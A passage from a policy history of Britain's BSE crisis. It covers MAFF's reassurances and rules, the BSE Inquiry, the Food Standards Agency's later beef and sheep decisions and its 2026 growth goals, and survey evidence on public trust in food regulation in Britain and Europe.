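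The clearest example concerns the meat on a cow's head. In February 1990 the Institute of Environmental Health Officers, whose members enforced the rules in slaughterhouses, warned MAFF that workers could not remove a brain without contaminating this meat. It proposed cutting the meat off first, which would have cost almost nothing. Agriculture ministers had "qualms" about the existing practice and thought they should ban it, but a senior official argued that new regulations would "fuel debate on BSE generally". He predicted demands for action on spinal cords and then on nerve trunks and lymph nodes, with grave consequences for the industry and its exports. The ministers accepted his argument and did not impose a ban.

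MAFF also found it hard to explain the rules it did make. It could not say that the offal ban protected people from a serious danger, so it insisted that the ban was not scientifically necessary. The people who had to carry out the ban believed MAFF, and a representative of those enforcing the rules in slaughterhouses later said that it had looked like "a bit of window dressing as opposed to serious public health matters". In 1995, inspectors made unannounced visits to abattoirs and found 48 per cent of those they visited breaking the offal rules, though this figure does not show how much banned offal reached food. Disbelief was probably not the only cause of the violations, since Cleeland describes the ban as so badly drafted that inspectors could hardly enforce it. MAFF began a rigorous enforcement campaign only after those visits, nearly six years after the ban came in.

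Research also threatened the message that beef was safe. MAFF did not commission a survey of apparently healthy cattle in abattoirs, although laboratories could have done one fairly cheaply and it would have helped show how many infected animals people were eating. Scientists did not begin a basic test of the scrapie theory until 1996, when they fed scrapie-infected rations to cattle to see whether they developed BSE. The government also kept the Public Health Laboratory Service, which normally tracked new diseases, out of BSE policy. The chief medical officer for Wales recalled that officials feared involving it would amount to admitting a possible risk to people.

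Van Zwanenberg and Millstone suggest that MAFF could have avoided the trap by calling the remaining risk small and acceptable. It could then have added cheap controls as they became available without contradicting itself. Nobody can know how shoppers would have reacted to such candour in 1990, and some might have stopped buying beef. The documents support the mechanism better for some decisions than for others. On head meat, an official wrote that a new rule would lead people to ask questions. But officials made the exemption for pigs and poultry to protect the renderers' market, and MacGregor's refusal to pay for sick cattle had much to do with money.

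### The inquiry's different verdict

In 1995 doctors began to find an unusual form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease in people who were exceptionally young to have it. On 20 March 1996 the government announced SEAC's conclusion that the patients had most probably caught it by eating food contaminated with BSE. The EU banned exports of British beef a week later.

A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips heard from more than 600 witnesses and reported in October 2000. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) reject the most serious charge against the ministry, that it had leaned "in favour of the agricultural producers to the detriment of the consumer". The inquiry found that the government had taken sensible measures, though often late and with poor enforcement, and that most of those responsible deserved credit. It also found that the government had not lied, because it believed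 the risk to people was remote. But the government had been so anxious to prevent an alarmist over-reaction that it did not tell the public, or the people enforcing the precautions, that there might be a risk to humans. The inquiry concluded that this campaign of reassurance was a mistake.

The Independent quoted the inquiry's explanation that officials and others felt "in their heart of hearts" that BSE would never kill people, even when they could see that it might. Several facts support this view of their motives. MAFF officials recommended compulsory slaughter before any outside committee did. Ministers made about 30 sets of BSE regulations between 1988 and 1995, when most of them thought the danger unlikely. Meldrum, whom critics accused of putting farmers first, raised concerns about nerve tissue in mechanically recovered meat in 1990, and in 1994 suggested banning the recovery of meat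 from the spinal column.

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone reply that the inquiry's own evidence is hard to reconcile with its verdict. The chief veterinary officer worried about exports from the start, and MAFF's rules repeatedly spared whatever was worth most to industry.

The two accounts differ more over motive than over events. Officials who thought the risk remote would give more weight to farmers' losses, which seemed certain. The inquiry may well be right that no one decided to sacrifice consumers. But MAFF also influenced the evidence behind officials' belief that the risk was remote. It chose the advisers, and one MAFF official told the inquiry that "the key to it" was who sat on the committee. It controlled the diseased brains that outside scientists needed and was slow to share them. Because they also had to protect sales, officials had little reason to look for proof that they were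 wrong. A dual mandate can therefore weaken a safety rule even when everyone involved is honest.

The inquiry's finding that the government did not lie is hardest to accept for June 1990, only weeks after SEAC had warned ministers. Gummer may have meant "perfectly safe" in the everyday sense of safe enough to eat, but he gave shoppers no sign of that. The Independent reported that the inquiry drew two lessons for later governments, that "uncertainty can justify action" and that advisers should not soften their assessment of a risk for fear of alarming the public.

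### Joined and separate responsibilities elsewhere in Europe

BSE spread to other countries through trade in cattle and feed, so several governments had to deal with the same disease under different arrangements. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone draw on research for the European Commission that covered policy in 11 countries. They conclude that governments generally took fewer precautions where one institution both sponsored the industry and protected consumers, as in Ireland, than where the two jobs were divided, as in Austria. This fits what happened in Britain, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the institutions. Ireland had much more BSE than Austria and a large beef export trade, so its government would have had more to lose from alarming customers under any arrangement.

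The European Commission had given responsibility for BSE mainly to its departments for agriculture and for industry and the internal market. Britain told the Commission about its feed ban in June 1988, but the Commission did not ban such feed for cattle across the EU until 1994. Meanwhile, British companies kept exporting meat and bone meal that they could no longer sell for cattle at home. Their exports to the rest of the EU rose from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 tonnes in 1989. In the summer of 1989, the Commission asked Britain to stop the trade, and Britain refused. The European Parliament later concluded that the Commission had consistently put the internal market ahead of health.

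Germany is a useful comparison because it faced BSE after scientists had largely settled the question of human risk. In November 2000, more than four years after the British announcement, its vets found the first infected cow born in the country. Beck and colleagues found that German government scientists nevertheless gave the public much the same assurances as British ones had, and withdrew them only when more cases appeared. They argue that government agencies in both countries controlled the official science, which left it open to alliances between experts and interest groups. Germany's health and agriculture ministers resigned in January 2001, and the government then strictly separated the bodies that assess risks from those that decide what to do about them. Beck and colleagues attribute the thoroughness of these reforms to Germany's political climate, since Germany recorded 125 infected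 cattle in its worst year and Britain had suffered far more.

### What the crisis cost

Cleeland, writing in about 2008, counted 164 British deaths from vCJD, and the total had reached 178 by the mid-2020s. In 1999 scientists could not rule out as many as a million cases. About 170,000 British cattle caught BSE, and the government had another 4.4 million killed as a precaution.

The beef trade that MAFF had tried to protect lost its entire export market, worth £700 million a year, and restrictions on British beef exports lasted until 2006. In the 12 months after March 1996, the value of the market for British beef fell by an estimated 36 per cent in real terms, including the lost exports. Officials in 1998 forecast that the agricultural departments would spend £4.2 billion on the crisis by 2001, mostly on compensation. Beck and colleagues give two estimates of the total economic loss, £3.7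 billion and £11 billion, without reconciling them.

Greater openness would not have prevented all of this. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone accept that people had already eaten many infected cattle by November 1986 and that eradication would have been hugely expensive even then. Nobody knows how many of the dead caught the disease from meat that a cheap measure would have kept off the market. The link between ministers' statements and the loss of trust is clearer. The BSE Inquiry found that in March 1996 people felt betrayed by the government and lost confidence in official statements about risk.

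## The Food Standards Agency and beef rules after 1996

In March 1997 the Labour Party, then in opposition, asked the nutrition scientist Philip James to design a new body to oversee food safety. He finished his report on 30 April, the day before Labour won the general election. Tony Blair, the new prime minister, welcomed the report and said he was "determined to rebuild that trust" in the safety of food. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) opened in April 2000, with a duty to protect consumers and no role in promoting farming or food companies.

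### A design to win back confidence

The University of Reading's *Proposed UK Food Standards Agency* reproduces James's summary of his report. He blamed the loss of confidence on secrecy and on a public belief that political and industrial interests were deciding food policy at the expense of health. He thought educating consumers would not reduce their distrust unless the government also changed the system. O'Neill later made a similar argument that institutions should deserve trust before they ask for it.

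James wanted the agency to restore public confidence in the handling of food problems within three years, but he expected a major effect on food poisoning to take longer. On that timetable, the agency could restore confidence before food had become much safer.

James proposed a commission of about ten people to run the agency. Some would come from industry, for their knowledge, but most would represent the public and consumers. The agency would report to Parliament through health ministers instead of the agriculture minister. According to Farmers Weekly's *NFU offers qualified welcome for plough to plate agency*, James also wanted it to work in the open, which he considered essential to its independence and, "ultimately, its credibility".

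In January 1998 Jack Cunningham, the agriculture minister, presented the government's plan for the agency to Parliament in a White Paper called *The Food Standards Agency: A Force for Change*. He told MPs that his ministry would go on sponsoring the food industry but would hand food safety to the agency (Hansard, 1998). The Meat Hygiene Service, which inspected slaughterhouses, would also move to the agency. The agency would be able to intervene in farming practices if it thought the ministry was doing too little to protect food.

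Cunningham said the agency would have to "command the confidence" of everyone with an interest in its work. It would do this by using the best scientific advice, consulting widely and routinely publishing the basis for its own advice. Publication makes it harder to weaken advice unnoticed, as officials did in 1990 with a draft by SEAC, the expert committee on BSE. A minister who rejected the agency's advice would have to do so in public. The National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003) confirms that the agency could publish advice without political agreement and that its Board met in public.

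Cunningham also made a version of the adoption argument to industry. He said an agency that could deal with genuine food safety problems would "have the credibility to reassure consumers when that is necessary". On this view, a regulator's reassurance is credible because the regulator can also ban the product.

Michael Jack, replying for the Conservatives, doubted that confidence had fallen as far as ministers believed. He quoted the supermarket chain Safeway, which said that most of its 6 million weekly shoppers still had confidence in it and had hardly changed their buying habits. He also asked how Cunningham would measure public confidence objectively. Cunningham said the government and the agency would decide whether to set targets. When they later set targets, the agency listed a measurable improvement in public confidence first and a 20 per cent cut in food-borne illness over five years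 second.

The law did not require the agency to be strict. Introducing the Bill in the Commons in 1999, the minister said it was meant to protect the public and, "more than that, to underpin public confidence" (Hansard, 1999). He added that the agency would have to weigh the size of a risk against the costs and benefits of reducing it. In the Lords, Baroness Hayman gave an assurance that the agency would put public health first, "free from any conflict of interest" (Hansard, 1999). Separation removed the duty to help farmers sell beef, but the agency still had to consider what its rules would cost them.

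### Beef on the bone

The ministry that had called beef safe in 1990 became very cautious after 1996. In December 1997 SEAC advised that nerve tissue close to the backbone of cattle could carry BSE. Butchers normally removed this tissue with the bone, but it stayed on T-bone steaks and rib joints. SEAC estimated a 5 per cent chance that it would cause one case of vCJD in Britain in 1998. At that rate, one death would be expected about every twenty years. Cunningham banned the sale of beef on the bone within two weeks, and the ban lasted until December 1999.

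The ban cost far less than killing the national herd, and SEAC could have been wrong about the risk, but many people still thought the ban absurd. Shoppers could see the bone in a steak and choose not to buy it, so a clear warning would have protected most of those who wanted protection. A warning would not have helped somebody eating soup in a restaurant, who cannot tell which bones went into the stock.

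Rothstein (2003), in *Precautionary Bans or Sacrificial Lambs?*, says that ministers decided on the ban entirely in private and that a public backlash followed. Cunningham had imposed the ban only a month before he presented his White Paper. Jack asked him whether the new agency would have done the same, or would have given people the facts and let them choose. Cunningham replied without answering the question, although he had just told MPs that consumers would "rightly always decide for themselves about their diet".

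A ministry with a dual mandate had thus made a very strict rule against a risk estimated to be very small. The most likely reason is the crisis itself, since after March 1996 any minister who left a known source of BSE in food, however small, risked comparison with John Gummer. The wish to regain trust probably led to a stricter rule than safety alone would have justified, and the public response suggests that people were not very grateful for it.

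### Beef from older cattle

The over-thirty-months rule, also introduced in 1996, did far more to protect people and cost far more. It kept meat from almost all cattle over thirty months old out of the food supply. BSE usually takes years to develop, so older infected cattle are more likely to carry high levels of infection. The government bought and destroyed the older animals, which cost hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

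The agency reviewed the rule and in 2003 advised ministers to replace it with testing. Laboratories could by then test the brains of slaughtered cattle for BSE, which had not been possible when the epidemic began. Abattoirs would still remove the most infectious tissues from every carcass. The epidemic had shrunk to a small fraction of its peak, and the agency judged that the change would add very little risk and that the old rule cost too much for the harm it still prevented. Ministers made the change in November 2005 but continued to exclude from the food supply cattle born before August 1996, when Britain tightened its controls on feed.

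Here the separation of duties helped farmers, who wanted to sell older cattle for food again. A ministry responsible for their sales would have had trouble persuading anyone that its reasons for allowing this were scientific. Shoppers had more reason to believe a body that gained nothing from selling beef and published its reasoning. Cunningham had promised this credible reassurance in 1998.

The two strictest beef rules of the period therefore came from MAFF, and the agency loosened the more expensive one. The agency faced a smaller epidemic and had a test that MAFF had lacked, so loosening the rule doesn't make it lax, and comparing its decisions with MAFF's isn't a fair way to judge the two institutions. But this history doesn't support the idea that separating protection from promotion automatically produces stricter rules.

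### Sausage skins and BSE in sheep

The agency's most revealing early decision concerned the possibility that British sheep had BSE. Some had eaten the same feed as the infected cattle, and experiments had shown that sheep could catch BSE by eating infected material. Vets had found no cases in the national flock, but BSE in sheep closely resembles scrapie, which many British sheep had, so they could have missed a few cases. An experiment on sheep brains might have settled the question, but scientists abandoned it in 2001 after discovering that cattle brain had contaminated the samples.

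Rothstein studied how the agency responded by reading its documents, attending public Board meetings, and interviewing officials, scientific advisers, and business and consumer representatives. The Board declined his interview requests. He then compared what the agency did with its three stated principles of putting consumers first, being open and being independent.

In December 2001 more than a hundred people attended a public meeting on BSE in sheep. The agency then formed a group of 12 to discuss the options in detail. Five of the 12 came from the agency, including its chief executive and the chairman and deputy chair of its Board. Two were scientists from government advisory committees. The farmers, the Welsh government and the Meat and Livestock Commission, a public body, had one member each. Only two members represented consumers. Abattoirs, shops and the makers of natural sausage skins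 had no members in the group.

The group recommended a ban on the use of sheep intestines, which are made into sausage skins. Cleaning and processing remove some of any infection, but nobody had measured how much. An Imperial College study assumed that processing cut the infection tenfold, in which case intestines could account for up to a third of people's total exposure. The consultancy DNV assumed a hundredfold cut and put the figure at about 9 per cent. It traced more than 80 per cent of the exposure to lymph nodes, which lie throughout the carcass and cannot practicably be removed by butchers. Because the estimates differed, the group assumed the worst case for sausage skins.

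Rothstein thinks this was a doubtful precaution. If DNV was right, a leg of lamb could carry five times as much infection as a meal of sausages, yet the agency said it did not advise people against eating sheep meat. A former SEAC member told him that a more consistent way to halve the risk would be to "cut every sheep in half and throw half away". The agency estimated that banning meat from mature sheep would cost £115 million in lost sales, and banning the skins £6.5 million. Rothstein suspects that it chose sausage skins because it needed to be seen to act and could do so at little cost to farmers.

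The agency's figures give it a better defence than he allows. On DNV's estimate, the ban on skins would cost about £0.7 million for each percentage point of exposure removed, while a ban on mature sheep would cost more than £1.1 million a point even if it removed all the exposure. The skins ban was therefore better value on either of the two studies the group had seen. The case is weaker if research paid for by the skin makers was right. It suggested that processing might remove up to ten times more infection than DNV had assumed, which would cut the share of exposure from skins to about 1 per cent and raise the cost of the ban to over £6 million a point. The makers also complained that the agency had left out other losses, such as sales of sausages across Europe.

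In 1990 MAFF had refused a cheap rule on head meat because it feared questions about nerves and lymph nodes. The FSA recommended its rule even though some of its Board members asked the same question about lymph nodes. In this case the new openness changed what the regulator could do, because the FSA had never told anybody that lamb was perfectly safe. It had said there was a theoretical risk, and had advised people who wanted to reduce that risk to avoid mutton and sausages in natural skins.

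The process was less impressive. The group's report came out two weeks before the Board met, although government guidance recommended at least 12 weeks for consultation. The agency said it had to hurry because a European scientific committee would discuss the subject that month. Board members received the skin makers' reply a day or two before the meeting and spent less than half an hour on the decision. A senior member of the group told Rothstein, "I don't understand what proportionate means." The Board's chairman had also chaired the group, so rejecting its advice would have embarrassed him. SEAC never gave a formal opinion on the relative risks.

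The Board backed the ban in June 2002 and sent its recommendation to Brussels, where the European Commission's scientists met in private. They gave more weight to the research that found little risk in the skins, and advised against further action unless the danger became probable. The Commission later proposed banning only one section of the intestine, the ileum, which the skin makers' own code of practice already required them to remove.

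Rothstein concluded that wider participation had done little to make the policy more robust, and that its value depended on who took part, what they knew and how much time they had. He found limited evidence that it could improve public confidence, mainly by winning over consumer groups and other people whose opinions carry weight, but he warned against generalising from one case. The agency's poll ratings rose, but this does not establish that the process contributed to the rise. The deputy chair urged Board members to remember the BSE years because people would judge the agency by them, which suggests that confidence mattered to the decision.

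### The growth goals of 2026

For the agency's first 25 years, critics mostly questioned whether it was independent enough of industry. In 2018 Erik Millstone, who had studied MAFF's handling of BSE, and the food policy scholar Tim Lang attacked its plan to let private inspectors do more of the work. In *Weakening UK food law enforcement*, they objected that food companies would be able to choose who "marks their homework". They wrote in The Conversation's *Brexit and food standards could get even worse* that the agency had been created to end this kind of deference to commerce.

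Ministers then made growth part of the agency's work. In the November 2025 Budget, the government asked the agency to "streamline food standards and hygiene regulation for large and regulation-compliant supermarkets". The government wanted one national system in England for regulating large food businesses, to support growth and cut unnecessary burdens while keeping consumers safe. Local councils now do most of this inspection, each in its own area.

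The agency accepted the request and broadened it. In *Future of Food Regulation programme*, Chaudhary and Cooper (2026) advised the Board to reform local inspection as well, because councils had lost staff over 15 years while the number of food businesses had grown. They promised to check every option for "unintended deregulatory consequences". They also dropped the Budget's description of supermarkets as compliant, since a company that follows the rules this year may not next year. The Board set up the programme in spring 2026.

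In July the government published five growth goals for the agency. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Food Standards Agency (FSA) economic growth goals* (2026) presents them as clear direction on how the agency can support the government's "overriding mission to deliver economic growth". The goals are:

- to help carry out a planned agreement with the EU on food and farm trade, which officials estimate could add up to £5.1 billion a year to the economy;
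- to design the national system for large food businesses;
- to help makers of meat and other foods grown from animal cells understand what evidence they need for approval, by February 2027;
- to use AI and better data to direct inspections towards the greatest risks;
- to support new targets and reporting on how healthy companies' food sales are.

None of the five sets a target for sales or product approvals. Most describe work that a regulator concerned only with safety might also do. The last is a stricter rule that could cost some companies money, and the government justifies it partly on grounds of growth, because obesity damages the economy.

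Critics objected before the goals appeared. In May, *Academic warns of risks with changing FSA’s remit* (Food Safety News, 2026) reported a leading academic's warning that plans for British regulators to help industry grow could repeat past mistakes and harm public health. According to the article, the agency's proposals included trying to promote the food sector's commercial interests. Millstone also published a critique of the agency's plans, *UK Food standards agency proposals for re-structuring how it regulates food-borne risks* (*Food Policy*, 2026).

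The Food Standards Agency's policy paper *FSA approach to growth* (August 2026) does not mention the critics. The agency says that protecting public health and consumers remains its main objective, and that it supports growth chiefly by "delivering our core functions efficiently and proportionately". It believes that openness keeps the confidence of the public and of trading partners. The BSE years, when Britain lost its whole export market for beef, are good evidence for the point about trading partners.

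### Whether the dual mandate has returned

In law, the agency's objectives are still to protect public health and consumers' interests in relation to food, as its chief executive, Katie Pettifer, told MPs in October 2025 (House of Commons, *Committee oral evidence*, 2025). It still answers to health ministers and publishes the papers on which its Board decides. MAFF, by contrast, had a duty to support producers and could keep its doubts private.

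The agency's paper also arguably repeats what ministers promised at the start. James wrote that food companies would benefit from a more coherent and predictable system, and Cunningham expected the agency to reassure customers. If growth is only a result of regulating well, the agency can ignore it when deciding how strict to be.

The 2026 goals go further than that, because they tell the agency which work to do first, and by when. A growth goal can influence a regulator through its timetable even if nobody asks the regulator to accept more danger. Staff preparing advice for makers of new foods have less time for hazards that no minister has listed. "Unnecessary burden" also has no fixed meaning when the size of a risk is unknown.

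So far, though, the national programme has moved towards more oversight of supermarkets. *Future of Food Regulation report to the FSA Board* (Antcliffe, 2026) compared six possible systems. One would have reduced official checks on companies that joined approved private inspection schemes, much like the arrangement Millstone and Lang had opposed. Officials left it off their shortlist because it relied too heavily on those schemes. They recommended developing two others. In one, large companies would send their data and audit results directly to the agency, and councils would remain responsible for enforcement. In the other, the agency would regulate the companies itself, with stronger powers to intervene.

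Antcliffe's reasoning rests on risk as well as growth. A single supermarket branch is usually low-risk, but ten retailers have nearly 97 per cent of the retail market, so one bad decision at a head office could affect most of the country. Some council officials replied that small businesses generally pose a higher risk, and they did not see why the agency was starting with large ones. The obvious reason is that ministers had asked it to. When officials scored the six systems, one criterion was greater influence over the food system "in support of growth", so growth was a factor in the choice, though the chosen system was not the lightest option.

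Grylls (2026), in *FSA pushes for Big Food data in massive food safety overhaul*, reports that the Board will review the plans in March 2027 and a public consultation will follow. Major changes would need a new Act of Parliament. The law firm Walker Morris, in *Goodbye FSA hello new food regulator*, doubts that ministers will find the time. It also notes that the governments in Wales and Northern Ireland, to which the agency also answers, may not want to use food rules to promote growth.

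Foods grown from animal cells will be a harder test of the agency's independence than supermarkets, whose risks inspectors know well. The government cites an estimate that these foods could add up to £2.1 billion to the economy by 2030, and the agency is judged partly on whether it makes regulation clearer "to improve investor confidence". The agency is also helping companies prepare the evidence that it will later judge. If that evidence leaves a long-term risk unresolved, the agency will have to decide whether to hold back a product that ministers have named as a source of growth.

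## Whether food reforms restored trust in Britain and Europe

The first of the FSA's early targets was a measurable improvement in public confidence, but there were no earlier figures to compare it with. In July 2002 the MP David Laws asked for survey figures for every year since 1997–98. Hazel Blears, a health minister, replied that the farm ministry had done no similar surveys before 2000 (Hansard, 2002).

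The first survey came after the agency had opened, so any recovery in trust between March 1996 and April 2000 went unrecorded. The BSE Inquiry judged that people felt betrayed in 1996, while the supermarket chain Safeway said that most of its shoppers still had confidence in it. Both could be right, since the inquiry was describing trust in government and Safeway trust in a shop.

### The British figures since 2000

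The agency's first annual surveys pleased ministers. Blears reported that 71 per cent of people had heard of the agency and that about 80 per cent of those trusted it. Only 13 per cent said they were not confident in its role in protecting health. Later surveys used different questions and sampled different groups of people.

| Date | Survey | Whose answers counted | Share trusting the FSA |
|---|---|---|---|
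| Published February 2002 | Annual, face to face | People who had heard of the FSA | About 80% |
| 2005–2007 | Annual, face to face | People who had heard of the FSA | About 60% |
| From autumn 2008 | Quarterly, face to face | People who had heard of the FSA | About 50% |
| May 2019 | Twice a year, face to face | People who had heard of the FSA | 66% |
| November 2019 | Twice a year, face to face | People who had heard of the FSA | 73% |
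| July 2020 to January 2023 | Food and You 2 | People who knew something about the FSA | 75–78% |
| April to July 2023 | Food and You 2 | People who knew something about the FSA | 69% |
| April to July 2024 | Food and You 2 | People who knew something about the FSA | 69% |
| May to August 2025 | Food and You 2 | People who knew something about the FSA | 79% |
| August 2023 | Monthly, online | People who knew something about the FSA | 60% |
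| June 2026 | Monthly, online | People who knew something about the FSA | 63% |

Surveys recorded a fall in trust of 30 percentage points in the agency's first decade and an almost complete recovery later, but much of that movement probably comes from the surveys themselves. *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker* (Bryson and Purdon, 2010), a review for the agency, explained the drop in 2008. Until 2007, interviewers showed people a scale from 1, "an organisation I don't trust", to 7, "an organisation I trust". When the agency moved the question to another survey, the top of the scale became "an organisation I trust completely". The agency counted people who chose 5, 6 or 7 as trusting it, and that share fell from about 60 to about 50 per cent once 7 meant complete trust.

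The scale also left out some people who probably trusted the agency. Of those who told interviewers they were "fairly confident" in it, 36 per cent chose 4, which the agency did not count as trust. The agency's chairman maintained in 2005 that trust had risen since the early surveys, so the 80 per cent reported in 2002 may have come from a more generous way of counting.

Bryson and Purdon also showed that confidence in the agency could rise even if nobody who knew it thought better of it. The agency's figure for confidence, unlike its figure for trust, covered everyone, including people who had never heard of it and mostly gave no opinion. If 60 people in 100 have heard of the agency, and 80 per cent of them are confident in it compared with 20 per cent of the rest, the total is 56. If 20 more hear of it and both percentages stay the same, the total rises to 68. The agency has gained something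 by becoming better known, but it has not necessarily regained the confidence of anyone who felt betrayed over beef.

The agency later replaced the numbered scale with answers in words, as Bryson and Purdon had advised. The Food Standards Agency's *Public Attitudes Tracker* (2020) reported that trust rose by 7 points between May and November 2019. People also became more worried about food waste, sugar and animal welfare over that period, so trust in a food regulator can rise along with worry about food. Only 12 per cent were concerned about BSE, the lowest figure for any of the 15 food safety issues listed.

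Since 2020 the agency's main survey has been Food and You 2, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. *Food and You 2 Annual Report* (Shillitoe, Clifford and Jenkins, 2026) gives the results of the survey's eleventh round, which 5,898 adults completed in summer 2025. The agency asked only people who knew at least a little about what it does whether they trusted it, and 79 per cent said they did, the highest share since the survey began. These people made up 58 per cent of the sample, so about 46 per cent of all adults both knew something about the agency and said they trusted it.

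### The fall in 2023 and the recovery

Trust in the agency fell from 78 per cent in the winter of 2022–23 to 69 per cent the following summer. The share of people who neither trusted nor distrusted it rose from 19 to 27 per cent, while distrust rose only from 1 to 2 per cent.

The agency hired the research company Ipsos to help it understand the fall. The Food Standards Agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* notes that the fall coincided with a general decline in trust in government. Other answers in Food and You 2 also point to a cause outside the agency, since people seem to have become warier of almost everyone who handled their food. In the same months, the share of people confident that restaurants made sure food was safe fell from 82 to 73 per cent. Confidence in food manufacturers fell by 7 percentage points and in farmers by 4.

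Distrust of government cannot easily explain what happened next, because trust in the agency was back at 78 per cent by the winter of 2024–25 even though trust in governments had fallen. The long-running *British Social Attitudes* survey measures whether people trust governments to put the country's interests above their party's. According to Research Live's *Public trust in government sees further decline*, the share who trusted them always or mostly fell to a record low of 14 per cent in 2023, and then to 12 per cent in the next results. NatCen's *Trust and confidence in Britain's system of government at record low* (2024) reported that a record 45 per cent almost never trusted them.

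Food prices do not explain the changes in trust much better. They were rising by about 19 per cent a year in March 2023, the fastest rate for more than 40 years, which may have made people less trusting of everyone selling food. But trust in the agency was still only 69 per cent in the summer of 2024, when food inflation had dropped sharply. Trust was then high in 2025, when food prices were again rising faster than prices in general. The recovery was not part of an international trend either. Food Safety Magazine's *UK Consumers Report High Confidence in National Food Safety, Regulatory Oversight* (2025) contrasted it with the United States, where two national surveys found confidence in food safety at an all-time low.

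A second survey casts doubt on whether trust recovered. Since August 2023 the Food Standards Agency has put almost the same question every month to about 2,000 members of the polling company YouGov's online panel. Trust was 60 per cent both at the start and in March 2026, and the agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026) gives 63 per cent for June. Panel members volunteer, while Food and You 2 invites randomly chosen households, though only about a quarter of the people invited to the latest round took part. The monthly survey began too late to show whether its panel also lost trust in early 2023.

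In 2025 the two surveys differed by about 18 points, twice the fall that had worried the agency. An official who judged the rules by their effect on trust might have tightened them in 2023 or left them alone, depending on which survey they read. Ipsos suggested that regulators need to decide whether to focus on being trustworthy or on measures of trust. It also found no set of actions that would guarantee high trust.

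### The European Union's reforms

In January 2002, the European Union responded to the BSE crisis by adopting Regulation 178/2002, often called the General Food Law. The law bans the sale of unsafe food and makes businesses responsible for complying. Each business must be able to name the supplier of its food and the businesses that bought it, so that officials can trace a bad batch. A business that discovers it has sold unsafe food must withdraw it and inform the authorities.

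The law also allows, but does not require, officials to take provisional precautionary measures when an assessment identifies a possible harm but the science remains uncertain. These measures must be proportionate, restrict trade no more than necessary, and be reviewed within a reasonable time.

The same law created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks and publishes scientific advice, while the Commission and the member states decide how to respond. Unlike the Commission departments that first handled BSE, EFSA has no market to protect. But it lacks the power to act on its own advice, and Jack Cunningham had thought such a power would make the FSA's reassurance credible.

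The law's preamble gives the confidence of consumers and trading partners as one reason for the reform. Trust has since both risen and fallen, while the law's main principles stayed in place. *Do Europeans trust the food system?* (FoodNavigator, 2021) described a survey of more than 19,900 people in 18 countries, most of them in the EU, which found that trust in every part of the food sector had risen by between 3 and 8 per cent since 2018. *EU survey shows trust decline but confidence in safety* (Food Safety News, 2024) reported that trust in the sector had fallen in a later survey of similar size, although confidence in food safety remained high.

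### Food and trust in six countries

TRUSTINFOOD, a research project that the European Commission funded from 2002 to 2004, tried to explain why people trust their food. Teams in Britain, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Norway and Portugal surveyed the public and studied how governments, companies and consumer groups behaved. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, they looked closely at beef, which was in crisis, and tomatoes, which had caused much less trouble. *Trust in Food in Europe* (Poppe and Kjærnes, 2003) reported the survey.

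According to Ouedraogo's *La confiance dans les aliments*, a review of the project's book, interviewers completed 8,575 usable telephone interviews with people aged 18 to 80. They asked about the safety of 12 foods, from eggs to fast-food burgers, and whether food had become better or worse in safety, quality, nutrition, value for money and ethics.

| Country | Interviews | Confidence that food is safe | Opinion of how food had changed |
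|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 1,000 | Highest | Positive or neutral |
| Britain | 1,800–2,000 | High | Most optimistic |
| Denmark | About 1,000 | High | Positive or neutral |
| Germany | 1,800–2,000 | Middling | Divided, with easterners more hopeful about the long term |
| Italy | 1,800–2,000 | Low | Pessimistic, except narrowly on safety |
| Portugal | About 1,000 | Low | Pessimistic |

Confidence was high in some countries only relative to the others. In every country except Norway, at least half the people interviewed had little confidence in the safety of the food they bought. People everywhere trusted fresh fruit and vegetables most, fresh meat less, and sausages, burgers and restaurant meals least.

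The project also combined answers into an index of trust in food. Times Higher Education (2004) reported that Britain scored highest on it, although Norwegians were the most confident when asked directly about the safety of their food. Small differences between the three leading countries therefore mean little, but Italy and Portugal scored below them on several measures.

The researchers explained trust in food by the relationships between consumers, food companies and the state, and rejected the idea that people decide how much to trust food by weighing information about individual risks. Someone who has bought from the same butcher for twenty years relies on familiarity, but someone who buys mince in a supermarket cannot know the farmer or the abattoir, and so relies on standards, labels and inspections. On this account, trust depends on whether those arrangements work and on whether officials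 and companies deal effectively with failures. People who think their institutions perform badly become pessimistic about food.

This explanation fits some otherwise puzzling results. Danes and Norwegians expressed similar levels of trust, although Denmark had fierce public arguments about food and Norway had few. Britain was among the most trusting countries despite having suffered the worst food scandal. Like Salvatore and Sassatelli's work for the same project, these results suggest that the number or size of scandals does not determine trust.

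The explanation is hard to test, however. People's opinion of how well the authorities perform is very close to their trust in them, so a correlation between the two shows little about which produces the other. People who already accept a food may also rate its regulator more favourably. Six countries are also few for testing a theory with so many influences. Kjærnes, Harvey and Warde (2007) concluded in *Conditions for Trust in Food* that each country seemed unique, and that Italians did not distrust food in the same way as the Portuguese. If so, a reform that restored trust in Britain might do little in Italy.

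The European law cannot explain the differences between countries, because it applied to every EU member and its main duties on businesses did not take effect until January 2005, well after the survey.

### Why Britain came out ahead

Wales, Harvey and Warde (2006), in *Recuperating from BSE*, asked how Britain, which they called the "villain of Europe", came to report the highest trust in food safety. They argued that BSE had quickly become a crisis of trust in government and science. The creation of the FSA addressed the crisis of trust in government. But they thought this reform complemented the big retailers' growing power over the supply chain, and that the two changes together gave people a new basis for trust.

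Supermarkets began taking on this role well before the agency opened. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a shop accused of selling unsafe food could defend itself by proving it had taken all reasonable precautions. This gave large retailers a strong reason to inspect their suppliers and keep records. In 1998 their trade association, the British Retail Consortium, published a common standard for doing so. A chain with its own name on the packet also had more to lose than a farmer selling anonymous beef, as in Akerlof's account of brand names.

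Recent figures are consistent with this argument. In Food and You 2, 84 per cent of people in 2025 were confident that shops and supermarkets made sure food was safe, compared with 60 per cent for takeaways and 45 per cent for delivery companies. When trust in the agency fell by 9 points in 2023, confidence in shops and supermarkets fell by only 4 points. Trust in shops does not seem to depend entirely on the regulator.

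The law still contributed, because the 1990 Act gave supermarkets the reason to check. A safety rule can therefore raise trust in a product without raising trust in the regulator, or without shoppers knowing that the rule exists. They credit the well-run shop instead. This supports the argument that regulation increases adoption, but it weakens the idea that the public must first trust the government.

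### Krebs's claim and the rival explanations

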